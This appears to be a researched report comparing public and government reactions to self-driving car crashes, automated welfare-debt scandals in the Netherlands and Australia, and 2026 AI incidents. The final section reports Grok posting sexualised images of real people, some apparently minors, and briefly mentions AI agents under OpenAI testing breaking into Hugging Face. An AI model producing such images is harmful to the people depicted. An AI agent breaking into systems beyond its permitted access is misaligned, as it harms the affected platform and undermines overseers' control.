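Crashes of self-driving cars are more direct evidence about AI than nuclear accidents or vaccine scares, because the technology that failed was a form of AI. In the United States, polls also go back far enough to show what people thought before and after the crashes.

Americans became more afraid of self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not after another dragged a pedestrian along a street in 2023. In China, where far more people trust self-driving cars, a crash that killed three students in 2025 caused an outcry against the carmaker, and the government tightened its rules within three weeks. The two countries' systems of government explain more of the difference between their reactions than trust does.

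### Trust in driverless cars before the crashes

Across the 29 countries in the ISSP survey, an average of 57% of adults were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. Bautista and colleagues counted people as uncomfortable if they chose 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Filipinos were the most uncomfortable, as they were on the other ISSP questions about AI, and Americans were more uncomfortable than average. South Koreans and Japanese were more comfortable than most.

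The ISSP data don't cover mainland China, but a 2024 survey called Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence does. Nana Bianca's *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?* reproduces its results:

| % who trust self-driving cars | A great deal or a lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| India | 51 | 35 | 14 |
| United States | 19 | 30 | 51 |
| Britain | 14 | 34 | 52 |
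| Japan | 14 | 65 | 21 |

Fewer Japanese than Americans trust self-driving cars a lot, but 79% of Japanese trust them at least a little, compared with 49% of Americans. Trust is much higher in China than in the United States by either measure.

The two countries also differed before the Chinese crash. *The benefits of autonomous driving are increasingly being seen*, a study by the German car-parts maker Continental, found that most people in China looked forward to self-driving cars, while 75% of Americans said automated driving would scare them.

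### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber stopped its road tests the next day. Arizona's governor, who had invited the company to test in the state, suspended its permission eight days after the crash.

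Federal investigators later blamed the employee's inattention, Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh that December and agreed to sell its self-driving unit two years later.

Congress passed no law in response. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on self-driving cars in September 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes that involved automated driving. The agency still did not require them to prove that a self-driving system was safe before using it on public roads.

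Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted to filing a false report about the accident, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

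### How much American fear changed

AAA, a motoring organisation formerly called the American Automobile Association, regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) reports the figures for 2017 and 2018, and AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reports the 2019 figure. Teslarati (2024) gives the figures for 2021 to 2024, and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) gives the latest.

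| AAA survey | % afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78 |
| December 2017 | 63 |
| April 2018, after the Uber death | 73 |
| Early 2019 | 71 |
| 2021 | 54 |
| 2022 | 55 |
| 2023 | 68 |
| 2024, after the Cruise accident | 66 |
| 2025 | 61 |

AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* reports that AAA changed its method and that only the figures from 2021 onwards are comparable with one another. The drop from 71% to 54% may therefore be due as much to the new method as to a change in opinion.

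Fear rose by 10 points after the Uber death and had barely fallen a year later. With roughly a thousand people in each poll, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. But the rise can't be attributed to Uber's crash alone, because a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in California five days later, killing its driver, and newspapers covered both stories at once. Fear had also fallen by 15 points during 2017, so the December figure may have been unusually low. In that case, some of the later rise was regression to the mean.

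After the crash, fear rose most among millennials, who had been the least afraid. MIT Technology Review's *Americans really don't trust self-driving cars* reports that the share of millennials who were afraid rose from 49% to 64%. Among all drivers, the share rose from 63% to 73%. Disappointment could explain the larger rise among millennials, but so could the larger share of them who were unafraid to begin with. The increase equals 29% of previously unafraid millennials and 27% of all previously unafraid drivers, so unafraid people in both groups were about equally likely to change their minds.

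After the Cruise accident, by contrast, AAA found no rise in fear. The big jump, to 68%, had come a year earlier, in figures AAA published in March 2023, seven months before the accident. No single crash explains that jump. AAA's Greg Brannon attributed the growing fear to the many well-publicised incidents involving current vehicle technology. The release of ChatGPT may also have contributed, although it came only three months before AAA published the figures.

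A 13-point rise occurred without any one dramatic accident, so the 10-point rise in 2018 is weaker evidence that the Uber death changed opinion. An analyst who used 2022 and 2023 to estimate normal drift, as the first section recommends, could not be confident that the death had any effect.

Cruise's dishonesty may have provoked less anger than researchers found among betrayed airline passengers, because those passengers had a relationship with the airline, while hardly anyone outside a few cities had ever ridden in a Cruise car. AAA also asked about fear of riding, not about anger at the company, and its first poll after the accident came about three months later. People may have been furious with Cruise in October 2023 without becoming any more afraid of self-driving cars.

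Other surveys disagree about what happened next. YouGov's *Americans warm to driverless cars though skepticism remains* found that people considered the cars somewhat safer in late 2024 than they had a year earlier. AAA's figure fell by 5 points between 2024 and 2025, but Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 2025 poll alone, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

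The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports the longest consistent series, from a separate yearly survey of about 2,000 drivers. Over those years, trust in fully self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis declined, but trust in driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, went up. Americans evidently distinguish between the two technologies, so a robotaxi accident would not necessarily hurt sales of cars with driver assistance.

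By chance, the same survey included 316 drivers both in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who had first wanted a car that could drive itself anywhere, 57% later preferred less automation, while 49% of those who had wanted no automation beyond warnings and momentary help later preferred more. Each group started at one end of the scale and could move only towards the middle, so much of the change is probably regression to the mean rather than disappointment.

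### Xiaomi in 2025

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, started selling its first car, the SU7, in March 2024, and by December the electric sedan was outselling Tesla's Model 3 in China. Three university students died when an SU7 crashed and caught fire on an expressway in Anhui province on 29 March 2025. The car's driver-assistance system had been on for less than 20 minutes, according to Fortune (2025). Caixin Global's *State reins in autonomous driving hype after deadly crash* (2025) reports that the car warned the driver to take control shortly before it hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h.

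Much of the anger was about Xiaomi's popular founder, Lei Jun, and his response. One hashtag about his response drew 330 million views on the social network Weibo, according to Dao Insights' *EV in trouble*, and people speculated that the victims had been unable to open the doors. The view count measures attention to the crash, not how many people were angry or at whom.

Xiaomi's shares fell 5.5% on 1 April, erasing nearly HK$70 billion (about US$9 billion) in market value, according to Lee's *Xiaomi shares sink after deadly EV crash*. But the shares had almost tripled in a year and were already well below their March peak. A recent sale of new shares also weighed on the price. In mid-May, Xiaomi's shares were still up about 45% since January.

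Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025) cites estimates by Citi that orders for Xiaomi's SU7 rose from 53,000 in February to 83,400 in March, then dropped to 35,600 in April. April orders were 57% below March's but only 33% below February's, because March had been unusually strong. Retail sales fell by just 7% between March and April, probably because many buyers had ordered their cars months before. Some customers were also unhappy with how Xiaomi had marketed one version of the car, which added to what Reuters' *Xiaomi’s new EV orders slump in China as consumer backlash grows* (2025) calls a growing backlash.

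The backlash didn't last. When Xiaomi launched its second model, the YU7, on 26 June 2025, it received about 289,000 orders in the first hour.

In October, an SU7 Ultra crashed and burned in Chengdu, and rescuers could not open its doors. The police suspected that the driver, who died, had been drinking. Xiaomi's shares fell 5.7% that day, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi's Stock Falls After Fatal Crash Involving SU7 Ultra EV*. That was slightly more than after the Anhui crash, although nobody blamed driver assistance for the crash in Chengdu. Investors seem to have worried about Xiaomi's reputation in both cases, so we can learn little about trust in AI from the share price.

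The data on orders, hashtags and share prices all concern one company. The 2024 survey could serve as a baseline for trust in self-driving cars in general, but the later Chinese figures come from a different question. China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) reports that 94% of Chinese road users feel safe in everyday travel, which includes walking and taking the bus. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a maker of car brakes supported the survey.

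### Who acted quickly?

On 16 April 2025, eighteen days after the Anhui crash, China's industry ministry summoned nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It told them to stop using the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Carmakers could also no longer test unfinished features on customers, and they needed official approval to send software updates to cars already sold, according to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

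Some of these rules predated the crash. According to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*, the ministry said the meeting was meant to clarify regulations on software updates introduced in February, a month before the students died. Police had also reminded carmakers that, under existing advertising law, a misleading advertisement can bring a fine of five to ten times its cost. Officials already had many of the rules they needed, and the crash gave them a reason to enforce them.

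American officials were no slower to take their first step:

| Accident | First official restriction | Days after the accident | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | Governor suspends testing | 8 | Uber |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | State suspends driverless permits | 22 | Cruise |
| Xiaomi, Anhui, 2025 | Ministry limits advertising, testing and updates | 18 | All carmakers in China |

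The American and Chinese responses differed mainly in who had to comply. American states decide which companies may test or operate driverless cars on their roads, while the federal government regulates the safety of the vehicles themselves. Arizona and California could therefore stop one company within weeks but could not set safety standards for cars across the country. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, whereas a Chinese carmaker needs the industry ministry's approval for each model it sells, which gives the ministry enough power to change the industry's behaviour in a single meeting.

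Misleading names for driver assistance show the same contrast. California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla in July 2022 of exaggerating what Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" could do, but a judge didn't agree until December 2025. In a survey reported by hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 81% of American respondents agreed with the ruling that the names may mislead people, so the delay wasn't due to public confidence in them.

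China was much slower to write detailed safety requirements. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) notes that in April 2026 China still had no mandatory nationwide safety rules for autonomous vehicles, and that cities often made their own. The government issued a mandatory standard for driver assistance on 27 June 2026, fifteen months after the crash, and it takes effect in January 2027. Central control let the government quickly ban certain words, but engineers and officials still had to agree on how to test the cars.

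### Could trust or censorship explain the contrast?

The fall in Xiaomi's orders fits the disappointment hypothesis, since Chinese trust had been high. But the Xiaomi and Uber cases differed at least as much in the public's exposure to the cars as in trust. Xiaomi was selling tens of thousands of cars a month with driver assistance, so many people knew an owner or were thinking of buying one, whereas Uber's car was a prototype that was not for sale. A crash involving a popular car would probably have hurt its maker in a distrustful country too.

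The type of data also differs. If researchers had only AAA's question for China and only order figures for the United States, the Chinese might look calm and the Americans angry, because Cruise's robotaxis were all off the road within a month, while Xiaomi was breaking sales records by the summer. But regulators, not customers, stopped Cruise, so its collapse doesn't measure public opinion either.

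Media control could have affected both trust and the reaction. Sidley mentions allegations that the Chinese authorities have censored reports of deadly crashes involving autonomous vehicles. If people hear about fewer crashes, they will think the cars are safer, and polls will show high trust. They would also stay calm after a crash because they never heard about it, rather than because they trusted the cars. In the United States, the AAA Foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes has added to people's doubts.

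Censorship did not suppress news of the Anhui crash, at least in the first days, when the crash was the most searched topic on Weibo, but it may have influenced whom people blamed. Criticising Lei Jun is safer than asking why the ministry had approved the car, so people could appear to be angry at only one company even if many also blamed officials. Researchers could test this with list experiments like those used to measure support for the Communist Party.

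### Robotaxis and opinion in 2026

Robotaxis have spread quickly in the United States despite the public's wariness. In spring 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, offered rides in 11 cities, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming—for Everyone Else*. Gallup found in October 2025 that 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up 12 points since 2018, but people were no more willing to own or use one than in 2018.

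In a February 2026 Pew survey, 71% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Riding may reassure people, but enthusiasts are also more likely to try it.

San Francisco is a useful case because the Cruise accident happened there and Waymo's cars are now widespread in the city. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. So the accident and the scandal that followed did not permanently turn the city against the technology. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*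 also reports more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates.

Los Angeles fits this pattern less well. Waymo operates there too, but in a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, most doubted that robotaxis were safe, and only 5% had recently used one (MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). In January, a Waymo car had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, also in the county, causing minor injuries. Without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether the crash affected the answers. Perhaps the presence of robotaxis isn't enough to make people comfortable, and in a county as large as Los Angeles most people seldom see one.

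People can accept self-driving cars and still want stricter safety rules. Texans support self-driving vehicles but also want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies, according to a poll described by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*. In China, 85% of respondents in the survey reported by China Daily supported stricter road safety measures, such as lower speed limits and more speed cameras.

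Outside these two countries, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight populations surveyed, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

Robotaxis may soon provide a much better test of how a trusting public in China reacts, because their operators could not blame passengers for a crash. In the Anhui crash, Xiaomi could point to the warnings received by the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. One forecast cited by Sidley puts 500,000 robotaxis on Chinese roads by 2030 and 1.9 million by 2035.

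## Automated welfare decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

When a government wrongly demands money from thousands of people, the public can take years to hear about it, whereas a fatal car crash is usually in the news within a day. In the Netherlands, years passed before the public learned that the tax authority had wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits. The public found out sooner in Australia, where a scheme nicknamed Robodebt raised unlawful debts against people who had received welfare payments.

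In both countries, the public reacted only once the failure became widely known. Australians were criticising Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, three years before a court ruled against it. The Dutch affair became a scandal only after journalists and MPs had investigated it. High trust in government may have helped keep the Dutch failure hidden, but the evidence for this is indirect. The scandal may have lowered Dutch trust in politicians, though by an unknown amount, because the pandemic and other political troubles came at the same time.

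### How small mistakes became large debts

The Dutch tax authority has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. From April 2013, a risk model scored new applications and changes to existing ones every month, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found discriminatory.

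Parents could also come under suspicion without the model. *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a team that looked for fraudulent childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, officials could stop the allowances of all its clients before investigating any of them.

Officials then applied an "all or nothing" rule. A parent who had forgotten a signature or paid too little of her share of the cost could lose the allowance for the whole year. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and she paid €700 of the remaining €1,000. She would be €300 short but have to repay €9,000. If officials also decided that she had acted with malice or gross negligence, she couldn't get a payment plan based on her income and would owe €375 a month for two years. Officials made this judgment against 25,000 to 35,000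 people between 2012 and 2019. A later sample suggested that 94% of these decisions were unjustified by the standards of 2020.

The model was probably responsible for only part of the harm, although people often call the affair an algorithm scandal. An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected more than 80,000 people, including applicants for rent benefits. By January 2024, the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims, equal to an eighth of the 44,000 people who have since received compensation. The study also compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly.

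That doesn't rule out problems with the model, because the study didn't examine whether the model had selected the right people. An earlier analysis found that the model often selected single people with low incomes and without Dutch nationality. They were therefore more likely to face a check in which one mistake could cost them a year's allowance.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with simple arithmetic, not AI. Welfare payments there depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the scheme often had only a yearly income figure from the tax office. It used income averaging, which divided that figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. For example, a woman who was unemployed for half the year and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was claiming benefits.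 If a fortnightly benefit of A$500 stops at earnings of A$1,000, the scheme would bill her for 13 fortnights, or A$6,500, although she owed nothing.

Recipients could disprove a debt with old payslips, but the scheme reviewed payments from as far back as 2010, and many people no longer had them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, found that income averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law.

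### From the first warnings to a public scandal

| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The practice begins | 2009 (all-or-nothing rule), 2013 (risk model) | 2015 (pilot), 2016 (online version) |
| Officials warn of problems | Late 2012 | January–February 2015 |
| Complaints reach ministers or MPs | By December 2013 | 2016 |
| The ombudsman reports | August 2017 | April 2017 |
| Wide public criticism | 2018–2019 | End of 2016 |
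| A court rules against the practice | October 2019 | November 2019 |
| The main inquiry reports | December 2020 | July 2023 |

In 2014, Dutch officials stopped payments to several hundred families who used the same childminding agency. They found no evidence of fraud at the agency and decided in 2015 to stop using this method. But the tax authority kept fighting the parents in court and didn't pass their objections to the responsible staff until the summer of 2017, as an MP complained in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. An adviser inside the authority recommended compensation in a March 2017 memo. Managers rejected the advice, and the memo became public only in autumn 2020.

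The Loop's *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* credits the broadcaster RTL, the newspaper *Trouw* and two MPs, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, with investigating the cases. The government often gave them internal memos with whole pages blacked out. In 2019, the journalists' questions led the authority to re-examine its case against the parents, and the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, then learned how weak the case was.

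Robodebt became controversial much sooner, but the government kept it going for another three years. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the social services department warned in early 2015 that the scheme might need a change in the law. The paper that went to the cabinet left out how the scheme would use averaging. Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP, recalls in *Royal commission blows lid on robodebt* (2023) that he was complaining publicly by 2016. Tribunals also ruled against averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish these first-level rulings, so most people with similar debts never heard of them.

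People can't react to a failure they don't know about, so the best baseline is the last poll before the failure became public, not the last one before the harm began. This puts the baseline at about 2018 for the Netherlands and mid-2016 for Australia.

### What happened to trust in government

Dutch trust in the government fell steeply around the time of the benefits scandal. *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* (Van der Heijden and Oberman) found that 69% of people trusted the government at the start of the pandemic and 29% a year and a half later. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, about halfway through that period.

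The timing makes it nearly impossible to isolate the scandal's effect. People in many countries rallied behind their governments in early 2020, so the 69% was unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway. A strict lockdown began on 15 December 2020, two days before the parliamentary inquiry reported, and a curfew began eight days after the cabinet resigned. It would have been hard to separate the effects of these events even with weekly polls.

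But the end of the rally can't explain the whole fall, because trust dropped below its pre-pandemic level. In late 2022, only 25% of people trusted the House of Representatives, the lowest share since Statistics Netherlands first asked in 2012, according to the agency's *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*. The scandal may have contributed, but so may the record 299 days that parties needed to form a government after the 2021 election.

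Trust probably stayed low because of other political issues. CBS's *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* reports that it was still 25% in 2025. In a government survey that year, people's main concerns included living costs, immigration, housing and political squabbling, according to DutchNews' *Public trust in politics falls further ahead of general election* (2025).

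If the scandal had been the main cause, we would also expect little trust in the officials and judges who had failed the parents. But almost 80% of people trusted the judiciary in late 2022, and 47% trusted civil servants in 2025, compared with 21% who trusted politicians. These figures are only weak evidence because they measure levels of trust rather than changes in it. Many people may also not have known that the courts had supported the tax authority for years.

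In Australia, Robodebt had no visible effect on trust in government. In the Australian Election Study, an academic survey held after each federal election, the share of voters who said people in government could be trusted was 26% in 2016, 25% in 2019 and 30% in 2022. Trust was already low before the scandal, and a survey held every three years could easily miss a temporary drop.

The OECD's own trust surveys began in 2021, too late to provide a baseline for either country. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of people with high or moderately high trust in their national government fell from 49% to 44% in the Netherlands and rose from 38% to 46% in Australia. Trust rose in Australia even though the Royal Commission held public hearings in that period. Its livestream drew 686,161 viewers, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But Australians had elected a new government in May 2022,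 so the hearings mostly embarrassed the previous one.

### Resignations, compensation and new rules

Snel resigned in December 2019, and Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2023). The ministers lost little by resigning, because an election was due two months later and they stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won that election and gained a seat. Leijten's Socialist Party, which had helped to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9.

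In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use, though no law required them to take part. The tax authority had stopped using the old risk model in July 2020, but by late 2024 the benefits agency was testing a new one for rent benefits and assessing its effect on human rights.

Compensation is still unfinished. One of the organisations handling claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026). *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify the procedure and its deadlines. The state may also have to pay more. On 25 November,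 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to questions to the government by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

Australia compensated victims sooner than the Netherlands but held its main inquiry later. In 2020 the government promised to refund the unlawful debts and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew. The governing coalition had won the 2019 election despite more than two years of complaints about the scheme. Labor promised the Royal Commission before it won the 2022 election. The Prime Minister's statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000.

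The new government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. Wider reform has been slow, and the federal government moved to regulate automated decisions only in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would make agencies assess the risks of automated decisions and explain them to the people affected (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

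Robodebt has also made some Australians quicker to suspect other systems. When parliament passed a bill on disability support in August 2026, Weisenberger (2026) asked in *Robodebt encore* whether it would lead to a repeat, although politicians denied plans for automation.

### Did high trust hide the Dutch failure?

Before the pandemic, well over half of Dutch people told Eurobarometer that they tended to trust their government, compared with about a third of people across the EU. That trust may have delayed the discovery by leading people to believe officials over parents accused of fraud.

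The parliamentary inquiry provides some support for this. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, and officials then treated its rulings as proof that they had no alternative. Ministers heard about individual parents but assumed these were fraud cases. Judges, ministers and officials thus relied on one another's judgement, and nobody examined the system as a whole.

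But this is evidence about trust within the state, not among the public. Suspicion of benefit claimants could also explain the delay. In 2013, the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected benefits using fake addresses, and politicians demanded tougher checks. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that MPs and journalists had helped to drive the harsh policy, so the reaction to the fraud contributed to the later failure.

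Robodebt caused an outcry within months of going online, while the Dutch failure took years to become a scandal. Australia's lower trust may help explain the difference, but Robodebt was also easier to notice. At its peak it contacted about 20,000 people a week, and people could readily see what was wrong with averaging incomes. Dutch parents had made different mistakes at different agencies, so each case could look like an exception. Despite the lower trust, the Australian government was slow to stop the scheme.

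There is less evidence that high trust made the Dutch reaction harsher. The cabinet's resignation fits that reading, but the election result two months later doesn't. The best support comes from how officials behaved afterwards. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose sources said at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. The government had decided to believe parents over its own records of the letters it had sent them, and officials feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. The ministry says it can't know the number without reassessing every file. Even if the sources are right, the generosity shows how strongly politicians and officials reacted, and the public may have reacted differently.

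If trust does hide failures, it could also mislead researchers who study AI. Suppose a faulty system harms 1,000 people a month in each of two countries. A wary public finds out after six months, when there are 6,000 victims, and a trusting one after five years, when there are 60,000. The trusting country would probably react more strongly, and researchers could attribute this to disappointment when the cause was that ten times as many people had been harmed. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the number of victims.

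## Two AI incidents of 2026: the Grok images and the Hugging Face break-in

In January 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was posting sexualised images of real people on the social network X. The public could see this failure as it happened, whereas the Dutch public took years to learn about the benefits affair. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

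Indonesia and Malaysia, where people are unusually enthusiastic about AI, were the first countries to block Grok. Their governments' legal powers and past behavior explain the blocks better than public opinion does. Excitement about AI later fell more in Britain and Germany, where people are wary of it, than in Indonesia and Malaysia, but the Grok images may have had little to do with this. There is good international polling from before the Hugging Face break-in, but none from afterwards.

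### How governments responded to the Grok images

Anyone on X could reply to a photo of a woman with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post an altered version. Reports of this began in May 2025, and by late December the practice had become a craze. An analysis of 24 hours in early January found that users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. In a separate sample of 20,000 images, about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

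X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but journalists could still get such images in late January.

By then, many governments had acted. The last column of the table comes from Ipsos (2025), which asked online adults in 30 countries whether AI products and services excited them.

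| Date in 2026 | Government | What it did | % excited about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | France | Ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors | 40 |
| 2 January | India | The IT ministry gave X 72 hours to act | 65 |
| 9 January | Japan | The Cabinet Office asked X for improvements | 46 |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok until 1 February | 80 |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok until 23 January | 77 |
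| 12 January | Britain | The regulator opened a formal investigation | 37 |
| 14 January | California | The attorney general opened an investigation | 38 (United States) |
| 16 January | Philippines | Blocked Grok until 21 January | – |
| 26 January | European Union | The Commission opened a formal investigation | – |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*), but French ministers and the Indian government had both acted eight days earlier. The three Southeast Asian governments stand out for the severity of their measures rather than their speed.

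Their measures were also short-lived. The longest block lasted 22 days, while European officials worked on the problem for the rest of the year. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, kept its investigation open in January even after X announced new restrictions. In September, it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). In October, it was still pressing X, by then over illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

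The EU banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos, in an amendment to its AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The amendment came into force in July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, mainly to simplify and postpone other parts of the act, and legislators added the ban later. They would probably have needed much longer if a bill had not already been going through parliament.

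The enthusiastic countries appeared to react most strongly in January, but by December the wary EU had the more lasting measure.

### Did high trust lead to the blocks?

In the 2025 Ipsos survey, Indonesia ranked first and Malaysia third for excitement about AI. 76% of Indonesians and 73% of Malaysians trusted their governments to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 39% of people in Britain. 72% of Indonesians also trusted companies that use AI to keep their personal data safe. One possible explanation for the blocks is that these trusting publics felt let down by the company and turned against it.

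The Philippines doesn't fit that reading. It was the third country to block Grok, and its people were the most worried about AI on all three ISSP questions. India doesn't fit either. Indians were more excited about AI (65%) than people in most countries, and they trusted AI companies slightly more than Malaysians did, but India's government left Grok online.

Laws on decency are a more obvious explanation. Indonesia blocked Grok because of the risk of AI-generated pornography, according to *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026). Pornography is illegal in both Indonesia and Malaysia, so officials there could object to much of what Grok produced without showing that the person pictured hadn't consented. In Britain, where most adult pornography is legal, Ofcom had to establish whether X had failed in its specific duties to protect people from illegal content.

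A country's reaction also depends on its executive's powers. An Indonesian minister can have a website blocked without going to court. In Britain, Ofcom must first investigate, give the company a chance to respond, and then get a court order before internet providers have to block anything. British ministers were angry enough to consider a ban, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on 9 January that he had asked for "all options to be on the table", but he had no quick way to impose a ban.

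Indonesia also had a history of blocking online services. It blocked TikTok for about a week in 2018 over pornography and other content, and in 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal and the games platform Steam because they had missed a deadline to register with the government. None of those blocks had anything to do with trust in AI, so the government could have blocked Grok without pressure from a disappointed public.

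India did not block Grok, even though it has strict obscenity laws, its government can block apps without going to court, and it has banned TikTok since 2020. These conditions are therefore not enough to explain why other countries did. The difference may lie in how X responded. Indian officials said that X had admitted mistakes, removed about 3,500 posts and deleted 600 accounts. In Malaysia, the regulator complained that X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied on users to report abuse and ignored the risks in the tool's design, according to Marketing-Interactive. Governments with strong blocking powers seem to have been likely to use them when X's response did not satisfy them.

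Some of the experts quoted in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) thought government action was probably inevitable because Grok had made deepfakes so easy to produce. That would explain why so many governments acted, but not why only a few of them blocked Grok.

Public trust could still have helped indirectly, since a minister whose public trusts the government to regulate AI may expect fewer complaints about censorship. But the blocks aren't evidence of this, because they show what ministers decided within days, not what people wanted.

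### What Europeans wanted

Polls about the images come mainly from Europe, and they show that the public was at least as severe as any government. YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* reports that 96% of Britons thought companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images. Ipsos' *Britons support banning phones in schools* also found support for making it illegal to create intimate images with AI without consent, and for fining and banning social media companies that let users share them.

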